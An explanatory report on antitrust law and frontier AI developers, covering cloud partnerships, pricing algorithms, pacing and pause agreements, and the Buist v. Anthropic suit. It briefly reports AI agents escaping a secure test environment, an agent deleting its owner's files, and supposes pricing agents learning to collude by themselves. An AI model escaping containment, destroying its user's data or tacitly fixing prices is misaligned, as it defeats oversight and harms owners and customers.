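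Directors can carry information between companies. The FTC staff note that one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information after giving up the seat. In the United States, Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing corporations, with some exceptions. An authority can therefore challenge a shared director without proving collusion. Section 8 doesn't apply when companies share the same information through a commercial contract.

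Cloud companies learn the most through such contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a marketplace where business customers can choose among models from several developers. According to the FTC staff, at least one cloud company could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, including figures it would probably not have had without the partnership. A cloud company that served two developers could pass one's planned price to the other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke cartel, with the cloud company as the hub, if the developers also have an understanding with each other, for example that each will hold its price because it knows through the hub that the other will. The FTC staff didn't report that any cloud company had done this. They were concerned that a cloud company might use what it learned to build competing products.

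Some contracts may discourage price cuts more directly. At least one partnership effectively required the developer to offer its models through the partner's cloud on the same terms as through its own service. The developer could not release a new model on its own service first or keep a substantially better one there. One cloud company wrote that it had also sought parity on pricing. A developer bound by price parity can't offer a discount on its own service without also lowering the price in the partner's marketplace. That makes the discount more expensive and reduces the gain from cheating on a cartel, if there is one. Parity clauses also have innocent explanations, since a cloud company that pays for the computers won't want to be left selling an older model.

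### When pricing software amounts to an agreement

Competitors who have never spoken may all buy the same pricing program, which recommends a price to each of them. Since August 2025, two American appeals courts have considered whether this amounts to an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same program. The customers had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, so the court considered only the licences. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, decided on 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a claim against casino hotels that had allegedly fed confidential pricing data into shared software. It found a conspiracy plausible, so the case can go ahead, but it did not decide whether the hotels had conspired.

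Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds that both rulings depended on whether the program pools information that competitors keep from the public. A claim can proceed if it does, but not if the program works on each client's data separately, because then there is no agreement to challenge. The law remains unclear for programs that mix a client's own data with information about the whole market.

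Under this test, a developer that set its fees with a program that read rivals' public price lists would be fairly safe, but several developers that gave one vendor their unpublished discounts would not be. Daniel Glad, a senior official of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in May 2026 that "software cannot launder collusion", which the law firm Mayer Brown took as a sign that criminal prosecutions would follow. An authority in Europe can act against more kinds of conduct, because a concerted practice is enough to break the law there. The European Commission's acting head of competition confirmed in March 2026 that a large inquiry into pricing algorithms was under way.

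Neither approach deals easily with a program that learns to collude by itself. Frontier developers could let AI agents set their prices. An agent that read only public price lists might find that every price cut started a price war, and stop cutting prices. Customers would then pay cartel prices even though nobody had pooled data or contacted a rival. The CMA has said in guidance on consumer law that a company is fully responsible for what its agents do, and Mayer Brown expects European authorities to take a similar position in competition cases. But that responsibility matters only if the conduct is illegal, and keeping prices high after watching rivals' prices generally isn't.

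By the end of November 2026, no competition authority or court had announced a finding of price fixing among frontier developers. The pricing cases that Mayer Brown describes concern hotels, casinos and a property manager. The consumers' September lawsuit concerns a slowdown, and its claims remain allegations.

### Ways of colluding on compute

An exclusive contract with a supplier is usually lawful. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone, which it might not have done for a customer that could leave the next month. But Microsoft sells its own AI products, so it was also deciding how much computing power a competitor could have.

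A group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over this contract on 13 October 2025. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, they allege that Microsoft used the exclusivity clause to restrict OpenAI's output and so keep its prices from falling. They say that with less compute, OpenAI could serve fewer customers or serve them worse, and that subscribers paid too much. They claim that ChatGPT cost 100 to 200 times as much per token as competing services during a price war in February 2025.

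That comparison helps them less than it seems to. A gap this large is hard to reconcile with a common price across the industry, and the subscribers don't allege one. They allege that one competitor restrained another. The price war also doesn't show that developers compete on price the rest of the time, because a cartel punishing a member for cheating would look much the same from outside.

According to TechRadar's *A secret agreement*, Microsoft argued in its defence that OpenAI alone sets its prices and that the contract is not the kind of agreement between competitors that the per se rule covers. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, reported that at a hearing on 9 April 2026 Microsoft also called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative. The subscribers buy from OpenAI, and a shortage of compute affects them only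 through OpenAI's decisions. Judge P. Casey Pitts accepted part of this defence. By 28 September 2026, according to Dreid (2026), in *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, he had refused to send the case to arbitration but had dismissed the antitrust claim. A judge who dismisses a claim at this stage decides only whether the allegations would be enough if they were true, so nobody has yet established what the contract did to the price of ChatGPT.

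Investment tied to purchases binds a developer to its supplier less visibly. The FTC staff put together these figures from public reports up to January 2025:

| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment linked to the last $4 billion invested |
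| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff call this circular spending because much of the money returns to the investor as payment for computing. At least one cloud company said publicly that it negotiated its investment and cloud sales separately, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. The investor risks less than the headline figure suggests. One investor wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

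This could help developers collude by making them predictable, though none of it is itself collusion between developers. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", and a company that knows how much compute a rival has ordered for next year can guess roughly how large a model the rival means to train. The FTC staff also worried that a cloud company might limit the compute it sells to developers other than its partner. If one cloud company did this alone, it would raise a question about market power, but if two agreed that each would serve only its own partner, they would be dividing the market, which the per se rule forbids.

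Joint buying of chips is harder to judge. Developers that order together may get a lower price from a powerful supplier, and customers may benefit. But the developers might also agree on a maximum price that any of them will pay outside the joint order, which is a buyers' cartel. Even in an honest joint order, each participant learns how many chips the others want and when. An independent purchasing agent that keeps each member's figures from the others would reduce this problem. Chips are also one of the largest costs in the business, so developers that pay the same for them have more similar costs and will find it easier to settle on a common price. The FTC staff describe Anthropic working with Amazon on the design of Amazon's chips, but this is cooperation between a customer and a supplier and raises fewer of these concerns.

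The pacing proposal includes an agreed limit on training, and the limit's effect on prices depends on what it covers. Suppose developers cap all the compute they use, and each already runs its computers at full capacity. A developer that cut its price would attract customers it could not serve. It would gain nothing from the cut, so X would equal C and the threshold would fall to zero. The cap would keep prices high even if the developers had never discussed prices. A cap on training alone would tend to lower prices, at least at first, because it leaves chips free to serve customers and developers with idle chips have a strong reason to look for business. A limit meant purely for safety could therefore exclude the compute that serves customers, and an authority would have reason to question a limit that included it.

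Cloud companies are well placed to verify a limit on training because a large run occupies thousands of their chips for weeks. But they also compete with some of the developers they would be checking, so the checks that made the limit credible would also give them more of the information that competition authorities don't want rivals to share.

### How authorities find out

Leniency for the first member to confess, which spared Daimler its fine in the exhaust case, makes cheating more attractive. Suppose each company in the four-member cartel expects fines and damages to cost it $5 million a month on average, which reduces its collusive profit to $20 million. A member that undercuts the others and confesses on the same day pays nothing, so the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Members also begin to worry about who will confess first.

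The European Commission and the CMA both offer leniency. In the United States, the Justice Department offers it but the FTC does not, because only the Justice Department prosecutes cartels as crimes. A British sector regulator with concurrent powers can investigate a cartel, but a company that wants leniency usually applies to the CMA. An AI safety body cannot offer leniency because it has no cartel fines to waive. Leniency is also of little use where there is no secret to reveal, as with a publicly announced pact or a shareholding that weakens competition by itself.

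An authority can pay employees and other whistleblowers for information even when no company wants to confess. According to Mayer Brown, the Justice Department has had a $1 million reward programme for tips about cartels since January 2026. A price cartel may involve only a few executives, while a forbidden training run needs engineers, chips and electricity, so it has many more potential witnesses. But some of them may be unwilling to contact the competition authority. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast has little reason to report an agreement to slow it down, but might well report a developer that was breaking one. A safety body would probably hear about the breach first, and the competition authority might not hear about either the agreement or the breach.

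Statistical screens flag prices that competition wouldn't produce, such as prices that stay level while costs fall, or discounts that several companies end in the same month. The best-known success came from two economists outside any authority. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The Justice Department investigated and in 1996 sued 24 firms, which settled.

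A competition authority can screen public data for signs of collusion without alerting anyone, and according to Mayer Brown the European Commission already uses AI tools to detect collusion. Screening is poorly suited to frontier AI because the price history is short, new models replace old ones within months, and the costs and discounts that would reveal a cartel are private. A sector regulator could do better because it can make companies report their costs and discounts regularly. A screen can only give a reason to investigate further, since companies that merely watch each other's price lists may produce the same pricing pattern as a cartel.

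Authorities usually need documents to prove an agreement. The FTC can demand them without suspecting any particular company, using its power to study an industry under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In January 2024 it sent compulsory orders under that section to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and almost everything known about the inside of their partnerships comes from the replies. But the study took a year, and the companies had stopped supplying information four months before it was published. Some of the models it covered were obsolete by then. For a suspected cartel, the Justice Department can move faster, with a grand jury and search warrants, and the European Commission and the CMA can inspect offices without warning.

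A sector regulator can routinely ask for such documents. Among AI safety bodies, the EU AI Office has statutory power to demand technical documents from developers. These might show that two developers stopped training in the same week, but probably not that one had asked the other to stop.

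## Agreements on the pace of development and on releases

If one developer did ask another to stop training, the legality of the request would depend on what the two then agreed. Safety cooperation can mean anything from swapping warnings about hackers to a joint halt, and the legal risk grows as companies give up more of their freedom to decide alone. An invented contract shows how. Four developers that together sell nearly all frontier AI agree to four clauses, one after another:

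1. They will tell one another the signatures of attacks on their models.
2. They will all test new models for the ability to break into computer networks, and will use the same test.
3. None of them will release a model that fails the test.
4. For the next six months, none of them will use more than a fixed amount of compute to train a model.

### From shared warnings to a joint cap

An attack signature is a trace that lets a defender recognise an attack, such as the wording of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Clause 1 is clearly an agreement, but it hardly restrains anyone. Each developer still prices, trains and releases as it likes, and can block attacks sooner. An American court would apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would probably fail at the first step because competition hasn't suffered. A European authority would ask whether rivals can learn from the information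 what a developer will do next in the market. Usually they can't, but if a signature shows hackers probing a model that its developer hasn't announced yet, the other three will know that a release is near. The developer can avoid this by removing the model's name before it sends the warning.

Clause 2 creates a product standard. It lets buyers compare four scores on one scale and choose the safer model, which is the kind of benefit American courts accept. A developer may still release a model that scores badly. The danger is in how the four design the test. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model clears it. If the test costs $20 million to run (an invented figure), the four can easily afford it, but a start-up may have to stay out of the market. After the steel-conduit case, a court would ask who voted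 on the test and whether outsiders could object. The four would also face legal trouble if they promised not to make their models safer than a pass requires. The European Commission fined the German carmakers for much the same promise about exhaust.

Under clause 3, the developers no longer decide for themselves what to release. A plaintiff would call this a limit on output and ask the court to apply the per se rule. The developers would reply that the clause is ancillary to the test. That reply is weak because the test works without the clause as drafted. A developer can measure a model, publish the score and sell the model anyway. The four developers would have a stronger argument if they created a certification mark that only passing models may carry, because a mark needs a rule against putting it on models that failed. But a developer could still sell a failed model without the mark,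 so this won't satisfy anyone who thinks failed models should not be sold at all.

If a court did apply the rule of reason to clause 3, the plaintiff would propose a less restrictive alternative, perhaps selling the failed model only to vetted security firms or blocking requests to write attack code. The clause would probably fail if either measure would remove the danger. Otherwise it might survive, provided that the court considers the danger at all.

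In the EU, clause 3 might be a restriction by object, since the treaty lists limits on production and technical development among prohibited agreements. This is less clear than it would be for a quota, because the clause concerns a single dangerous ability. The developers could then turn to Article 101(3), but they would have to prove that the promise was indispensable. If an executive had written in an email that her company would hold back a failed model whatever its rivals did, the email would damage that defence, because it suggests that her company, at least, did not need the agreement.

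Clause 4 applies to every model, including those that would have passed the test. If the cap is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and only one of the four developers had planned a larger training run, the other three give up nothing and no longer have to fear that the fourth will overtake them. If none of them had planned to exceed the cap, it changes nothing. A case that depends on effects would then fail, but the cap could still be illegal per se or by object.

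The developers' best argument in an American court is that clause 4 is new. Courts reserve the per se rule for practices they know from long experience to be harmful, and they have no such experience with caps on AI training. But under the rule of reason, the four developers would still need to show how slower progress helps competition, and the American engineers lost when they argued that competition itself was dangerous. In Europe, the fourth condition of Article 101(3) would be the hardest to meet, though the developers could argue that they still compete on price and on how well they use their compute.

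Different facts could change each of these answers:

| Clause | As drafted | Riskier if | Safer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share attack signatures | Probably lawful | The signatures reveal customers or unreleased models, or all four promise to cut off the same customers | A neutral body removes commercial details, and smaller developers can join |
| 2. Use a common test | Probably lawful | The test suits the members' own models, or they promise not to exceed it | Outsiders help to design it, and each developer decides what to do about its score |
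| 3. Withhold models that fail | Uncertain | One developer's failure also stops the other three, or rivals vote on who has passed | An independent tester looks for one well-defined danger, and the ban ends when the developer fixes the model |
| 4. Cap training compute for six months | Probably unlawful | The cap includes compute that serves customers, or the members can extend it by vote | Only a failed test triggers it, or a statute requires it |

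A court could judge each clause separately. The benefits of clause 1 can't justify clause 4, because developers can share attack signatures without capping anyone's compute. Clause 1 may also help a plaintiff who later alleges a secret cap. If security staff from all four companies meet every month, the plaintiff can point to each meeting as an opportunity to agree one.

### Model copying and Project Glasswing

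In April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began working together to stop others from copying their models. A company can copy much of what a model does by sending it many questions and training a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation. If the three companies only compare usage patterns that reveal copying, their cooperation resembles clause 1.

It is somewhat riskier than clause 1, though, because the copier may be a competitor. Unlike a hacker who steals data, a company that copies a model may sell customers something similar for much less. Each developer can enforce its own terms of use and close the copier's account. But if the three agreed to close the same accounts, a plaintiff could call it a group boycott, and American courts have condemned some boycotts per se. The three would be safer if they shared the warning and each then decided for itself what to do about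 the customer. They would also need to avoid agreeing on how many questions a customer may ask, since that limit would also affect honest customers.

Project Glasswing is a consortium whose members use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to AI Central, the members share sensitive technical information, and only they can use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has described as far more capable than any publicly available system. In April an article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act and that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

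The criticism is strongest if members help decide who else can join. Anthropic may generally choose its own customers, and if it alone decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general sale, there would be no agreement to challenge. But if a member that sells security software persuaded Anthropic to keep a competitor out, the two would have agreed to deprive a rival of a tool it may need. The length of the restriction would also matter. Defenders need a head start to repair the flaws Mythos finds, but that reason weakens once they have repaired them.

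ProMarket's complaint about exaggeration is harder to settle with the ordinary tools of competition law. A lawyer can read the membership rules, but finding out whether the danger justifies them requires testing Mythos. Even if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, that wouldn't prove collusion, since a company can exaggerate on its own.

### Plans for a coordinated pause

In 2021, when a joint slowdown was still largely hypothetical, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield wrote about the tension between competition law and cooperative AI development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks no developer could be confident that the others would pause too.

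Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett then proposed a pause that starts when something goes wrong. As Felstead describes their scheme, it has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop developing similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce the risk.
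5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

This goes further than clause 3, which stops only the release of the failed model. It is also more targeted than clause 4, because developers stop only after a test has found a problem. But the third step is legally awkward. If one developer's model fails and takes three weeks to repair, the other three developers, whose models haven't failed, also lose up to three weeks of work, and customers cannot get a better model from any of them in the meantime.

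Alaga and Schuett described several versions of the scheme, and Felstead finds that the legal risk rises with the commitment each one requires. He sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, but a formal agreement to pause could fall under the per se rule. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

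Separate contracts help less than they might seem to, because the auditor could be the hub of a hub-and-spoke agreement if each developer signs because it knows that its rivals have accepted the same terms. But if each contract required a developer to stop only when its own model failed, the four would merely be buying the same inspection service. That would give up the third step, which is meant to keep the others from running into the same danger.

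In June 2026, Felstead reported that the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had called for the option of a pause in AI development. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted developers in several countries to take part, and said that a pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Such an offer becomes an agreement only when another developer accepts it. Three months later, subscribers went to court, claiming that other developers had accepted the offer.

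### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, and the plaintiffs want to represent every other paid subscriber in the country. *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) places them in Florida and California. Their only claim is that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They ask for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

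In *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, Levine (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within about an hour, and Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Hassabis linked the essay to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. On 14 September, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

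The complaint also describes private contact. Levine reports that in July executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs say a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then, and they also cite the talks among these three companies that Chris Lehane of OpenAI confirmed.

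Lehane confirmed that the companies talked, but what they discussed matters more than how often they spoke. If they discussed how to keep agents inside a test environment, the talks were close to clause 1. If they shared the dates of their next training runs, a European authority could call that a concerted practice. European courts presume that a company takes a rival's confidential plans into account if it hears them and stays in the market. A plaintiff in an American court would still need to show that the talks led to an agreement.

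The complaint's theory of harm is a quality-adjusted overcharge. Subscribers pay for a developer's best model and for later improvements. Suppose competition would have made a $20 subscription worth $26 to a customer by the spring, but a slowdown holds it at $22. The customer still pays $20 but has lost $4 of value. To prove this, an economist would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement.

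Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow AI for safety but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. That concession is sensible because American law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The request for an exemption may still help the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew about the legal problem and went ahead anyway. Stan notes that the plaintiffs cite the request, along with Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

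In September, nobody publicly named a cap, a date or a waiting period, so it is unclear what the companies allegedly agreed to. Altman committed OpenAI only to admitting outside evaluators, which a developer can do without slowing down. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest. According to Levine, its executives didn't sign the July statement and Lehane's talks involved the other three companies, so the plaintiffs have little evidence beyond Musk's post.

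The plaintiffs also concede that the agreement hasn't affected products yet, because development takes months, but they argue that it has already changed what the companies plan to invest and release. The lack of an effect so far is a serious problem for the damages claim, since even under the per se rule a private plaintiff has to show a loss of its own. The request for a court order is stronger, because a threatened loss is enough.

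When a slowdown does appear, it may have a cause other than an agreement. In late September OpenAI paused training for the second time after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment, which was a good reason to pause regardless of what its rivals were doing. Anthropic's delay to its next model, announced on 30 November, is a more useful example for the plaintiffs, but Anthropic can say that it acted alone.

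A case about memory chips in the same federal district has nearly the opposite strengths. Buyers allege that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron conspired to restrict the supply of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. According to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead*, the buyers say the companies cut production at the same time and moved together into the memory that AI chips use, and that prices rose by 171.8 percent in a year. The companies replied that rivals in a concentrated market naturally watch each other like hawks. On 14 November 2026, Judge Noël Wise let the case proceed because the alleged conduct was more like "hawks flying in formation".

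The DRAM buyers can point to plenty of suspicious conduct but need to persuade a court that an agreement lay behind it. The AI subscribers can cite the executives' words, but when they sued, the developers had done almost nothing that matched those words. The subscribers' case will become stronger if the developers now delay their models by similar amounts at similar times.

The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the subscribers opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to let it separate, according to a 16 November report, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling keeps SpaceXAI in the case but doesn't decide whether anyone colluded. As of that report, the suit was still only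 a proposed class action. Levine lists a first case conference for 23 December.

By contrast, the four nonprofits that sued five developers in California on 12 November want the court to stop them from developing or deploying new models, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported. If the court ordered this, the companies would be following the order, not an agreement with each other. A settlement could be riskier, because if the five negotiated a common timetable among themselves and offered it to the nonprofits, their agreement might closely resemble clause 4.

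### The lawyers' dispute over pacing

John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers' own statements have put them in a difficult position. He told Clubic, a French technology site, that competition economists first look at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. In his view, the developers could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.

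This is good advice for anyone drafting a new agreement, but it probably comes too late for the September proposal, which openly called for a slowdown. A court can also look past the wording. If the developers wrote a protocol that took six months to complete but could have taken six weeks, a plaintiff would say that its purpose was delay. Bergmayer's distinction works only if the safety work determines how long the developers wait.

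Clubic reports that Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former second-in-command of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks developers who collectively agreed not to deploy safety measures could be accused of manipulating quality. The carmaker cases support his view. On this view, developers could face legal trouble for cooperating to make AI less safe as well as for cooperating to slow it down.

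The argument about quality, though, both supports and weakens the case for pacing agreements. Safety is part of a model's quality, but so is the ability to write software or solve a mathematical problem. A pacing agreement holds back such abilities in order to improve safety. Some customers would welcome that trade-off and others would not, and competition normally lets each group buy what it prefers.

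Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that competition can also make models safe. According to Clubic, he thinks developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour themselves, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. His argument is plausible when an agent deletes its owner's files, but much less so when a model helps its buyer attack somebody else.

Alford also explains that the developers want an exemption because, as supporters of pacing also say, they don't want to slow down alone while their rivals go at full speed. But this makes it harder for a developer that slows down to deny later that there was an agreement. If slowing down alone would have been bad for business, a plaintiff will ask why the developer did it unless it knew that its rivals would slow down too. The developer's best answer would be a reason of its own, such as a failed test or an escaped agent.

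David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, takes the opposite view from Bergmayer on output. According to Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk both increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them.

The second half of this argument requires the pause to be ancillary to a main project, and an agreement that consists only of a pause has none. Lawrence's side could answer that the main project is joint safety research, and that no developer will share its best researchers while a rival uses the time to get ahead. That answer fits a short pause tied to a particular problem better than it fits clause 4, which runs for six months whatever the researchers find. Felstead is more cautious than Lawrence and thinks developers should get a narrow mechanism for safety coordination but no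 general exemption from antitrust law.

Lawrence's claim about output is more original, and it may avoid the argument that defeated the engineers, who asked the Supreme Court to accept less competition in return for safer buildings. Lawrence says that preventing a disaster increases output in the long run, a benefit that competition law already recognises. Suppose a six-month pause lowers the industry's output over the next ten years by 2 percent, but removes a 5 percent risk of a disaster that would destroy half of that output. The pause prevents an expected loss of 2.5 percent, which is more than the 2 percent reduction, so it increases expected output overall. If the risk is only 3 percent, the pause prevents an expected loss of 1.5 percent and reduces expected output overall.

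All these figures are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to establish in court. The companies that want the pause also know most about the risk. A plaintiff could hire experts who put the risk close to zero, and the judge would have to choose between estimates of an event that has never happened. The justices worried in 1978 that every industry with a dangerous product would make this kind of argument. Lawrence could answer that few products threaten to destroy half an industry's output, but he would first have to prove that frontier AI does.

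## United States: the Justice Department, the FTC, the states and private plaintiffs

A court will consider Lawrence's argument about long-run output only if somebody brings a case. In the United States, the Justice Department, the FTC, any state attorney general and any customer who has lost money can each sue over the same agreement without the others' permission. If a developer convinces one of them that its cooperation is harmless, the others can still sue.

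### Four kinds of enforcer

| Enforcer | Law it uses | What it can obtain | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department (Antitrust Division) | The Sherman Act, as a criminal or a civil law | For a crime, up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines of $100 million or more for companies. In a civil case, a court order. | It must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. |
| FTC | Section 5 of the FTC Act | An order to stop, and penalties if the company breaks the order | It cannot prosecute crimes and usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of competition law. |
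| State attorneys general | Federal competition law and their own state's | Court orders, and triple damages on behalf of residents | Most have small staffs and budgets. |
| Private plaintiffs | The same federal and state laws | Triple damages, legal costs and court orders | They must show a loss or threatened loss of their own, and can demand documents only after they sue. |

The Justice Department reserves criminal charges for conduct under the per se rule, such as secret price fixing, and takes other cases to civil court. In a May 2026 speech published by the Department, Daniel Glad of the Antitrust Division called these "distinct judgments applied to distinct records". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that the Division charges individuals as well as companies, and executives can't escape liability by leaving the coordination to a machine. Two executives who secretly agreed on token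 prices would risk prison. Executives who called for a slowdown on their own websites probably wouldn't, because prosecutors would have to use a theory that no court has accepted to persuade a jury that a public appeal for safety was a crime. A civil suit to end the agreement would be much easier.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", which covers whatever Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits and somewhat more. The FTC has used it against companies that invited a rival to collude and got no answer. In 2006 it accused Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a conference call with stock analysts to tell the other publisher how their price war could end. Section 1 didn't apply because there was no agreement, but the FTC treated the invitation itself as unfair, and Valassis settled.

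Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same has a similar structure. The FTC could call it an invitation to collude, even if no rival accepted. But Valassis wanted higher prices, while Anthropic gave a safety reason and has asked the government for rules and a waiver. American law generally protects such requests. Valassis also settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory in that case.

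State attorneys general can sue on behalf of people who cannot get damages under federal law, which generally gives them only to direct buyers. A business that gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud may count as an indirect buyer. California and many other states let such buyers sue under state law.

Private claims can be the most expensive. Suppose a slowdown costs each of 10 million subscribers $4 a month for a year. The loss is $480 million, and tripled damages are $1.44 billion. Each defendant is liable for the whole sum, minus whatever the others have paid to settle. If three of four developers settle for $100 million each, the fourth could owe $1.14 billion even if it played the smallest part. This helps explain why a company might want a statute and not just informal assurance from an agency.

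### How the two federal agencies divide the work

The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil antitrust cases, so each checks with the other before it opens an investigation. The agency with more experience in the industry usually takes the case, but a suspected crime has to go to the Justice Department.

The FTC moved first on AI, opening the partnership study in January 2024 under Lina Khan, then its chair. O'Brien (2024), in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*, quoted her as asking whether the investments let dominant companies "exert undue influence or gain privileged access". That June, Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Antitrust Division, told the Financial Times that he would urgently examine the industry, from chips and computing power to cloud services. He saw a need to hurry because an authority that acts in real time can be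 less invasive, according to Euro2day's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek version of the interview. The same month, the agencies divided the main targets, with the Justice Department taking Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI.

That division mainly concerned market power, so it doesn't settle who would handle collusion among developers in 2026. The FTC has read the partnership contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Justice Department knows Google well from its two active cases against the company, which are listed in a department budget document that also describes a growing number of investigations involving AI. A secret cartel would almost certainly go to the Justice Department, but either agency could take a publicly announced pacing agreement.

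Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, has been less worried than Khan about competition between AI models. He and Commissioner Holyoak voted to approve the partnership report but objected to its predictions about the industry. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, they thought a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support those predictions, and advised readers to skip them or read them "with tremendous skepticism". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that on 19 August 2026 Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases. He saw more danger in chips, energy and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze the developers.

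Amodei published his essay less than four weeks later. A pacing agreement would reduce the frequent releases that reassured Ferguson, so his August view is a poor guide to how he would judge such an agreement.

### What officials have said about an exemption

The Antitrust Division was watching cooperation among developers before September. On 16 April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then its acting head, said that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but that companies must not break the rules on sharing information and collaborating. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that he declined to comment on the work of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against model copying, except to say that the Division monitored the area. He was open to "nuanced new approaches", so his remarks were a general warning, not an accusation.

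Ferguson responded to the pacing proposal at Georgetown University on 15 September. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, quoted him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulation would protect them from new competitors. Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, cites a Reuters report from the same day in which he said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

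Ferguson's objection is strongest against a package that combines costly rules for everyone with permission for the leading companies to coordinate. It is weaker against a narrow permission to talk about safety, especially if small companies can join the talks. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, which competes with the frontier developers, shared Ferguson's concern and objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

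Two officials from the previous administration, Khan and Kanter, suggested for different reasons that safety doesn't depend on agreement among developers. Khan wrote on 14 September that existing law already covered "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", so an authority could act against a dangerous model without any such agreement. Kanter said in a podcast on 19 September that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate joint work on safety and security anyway.

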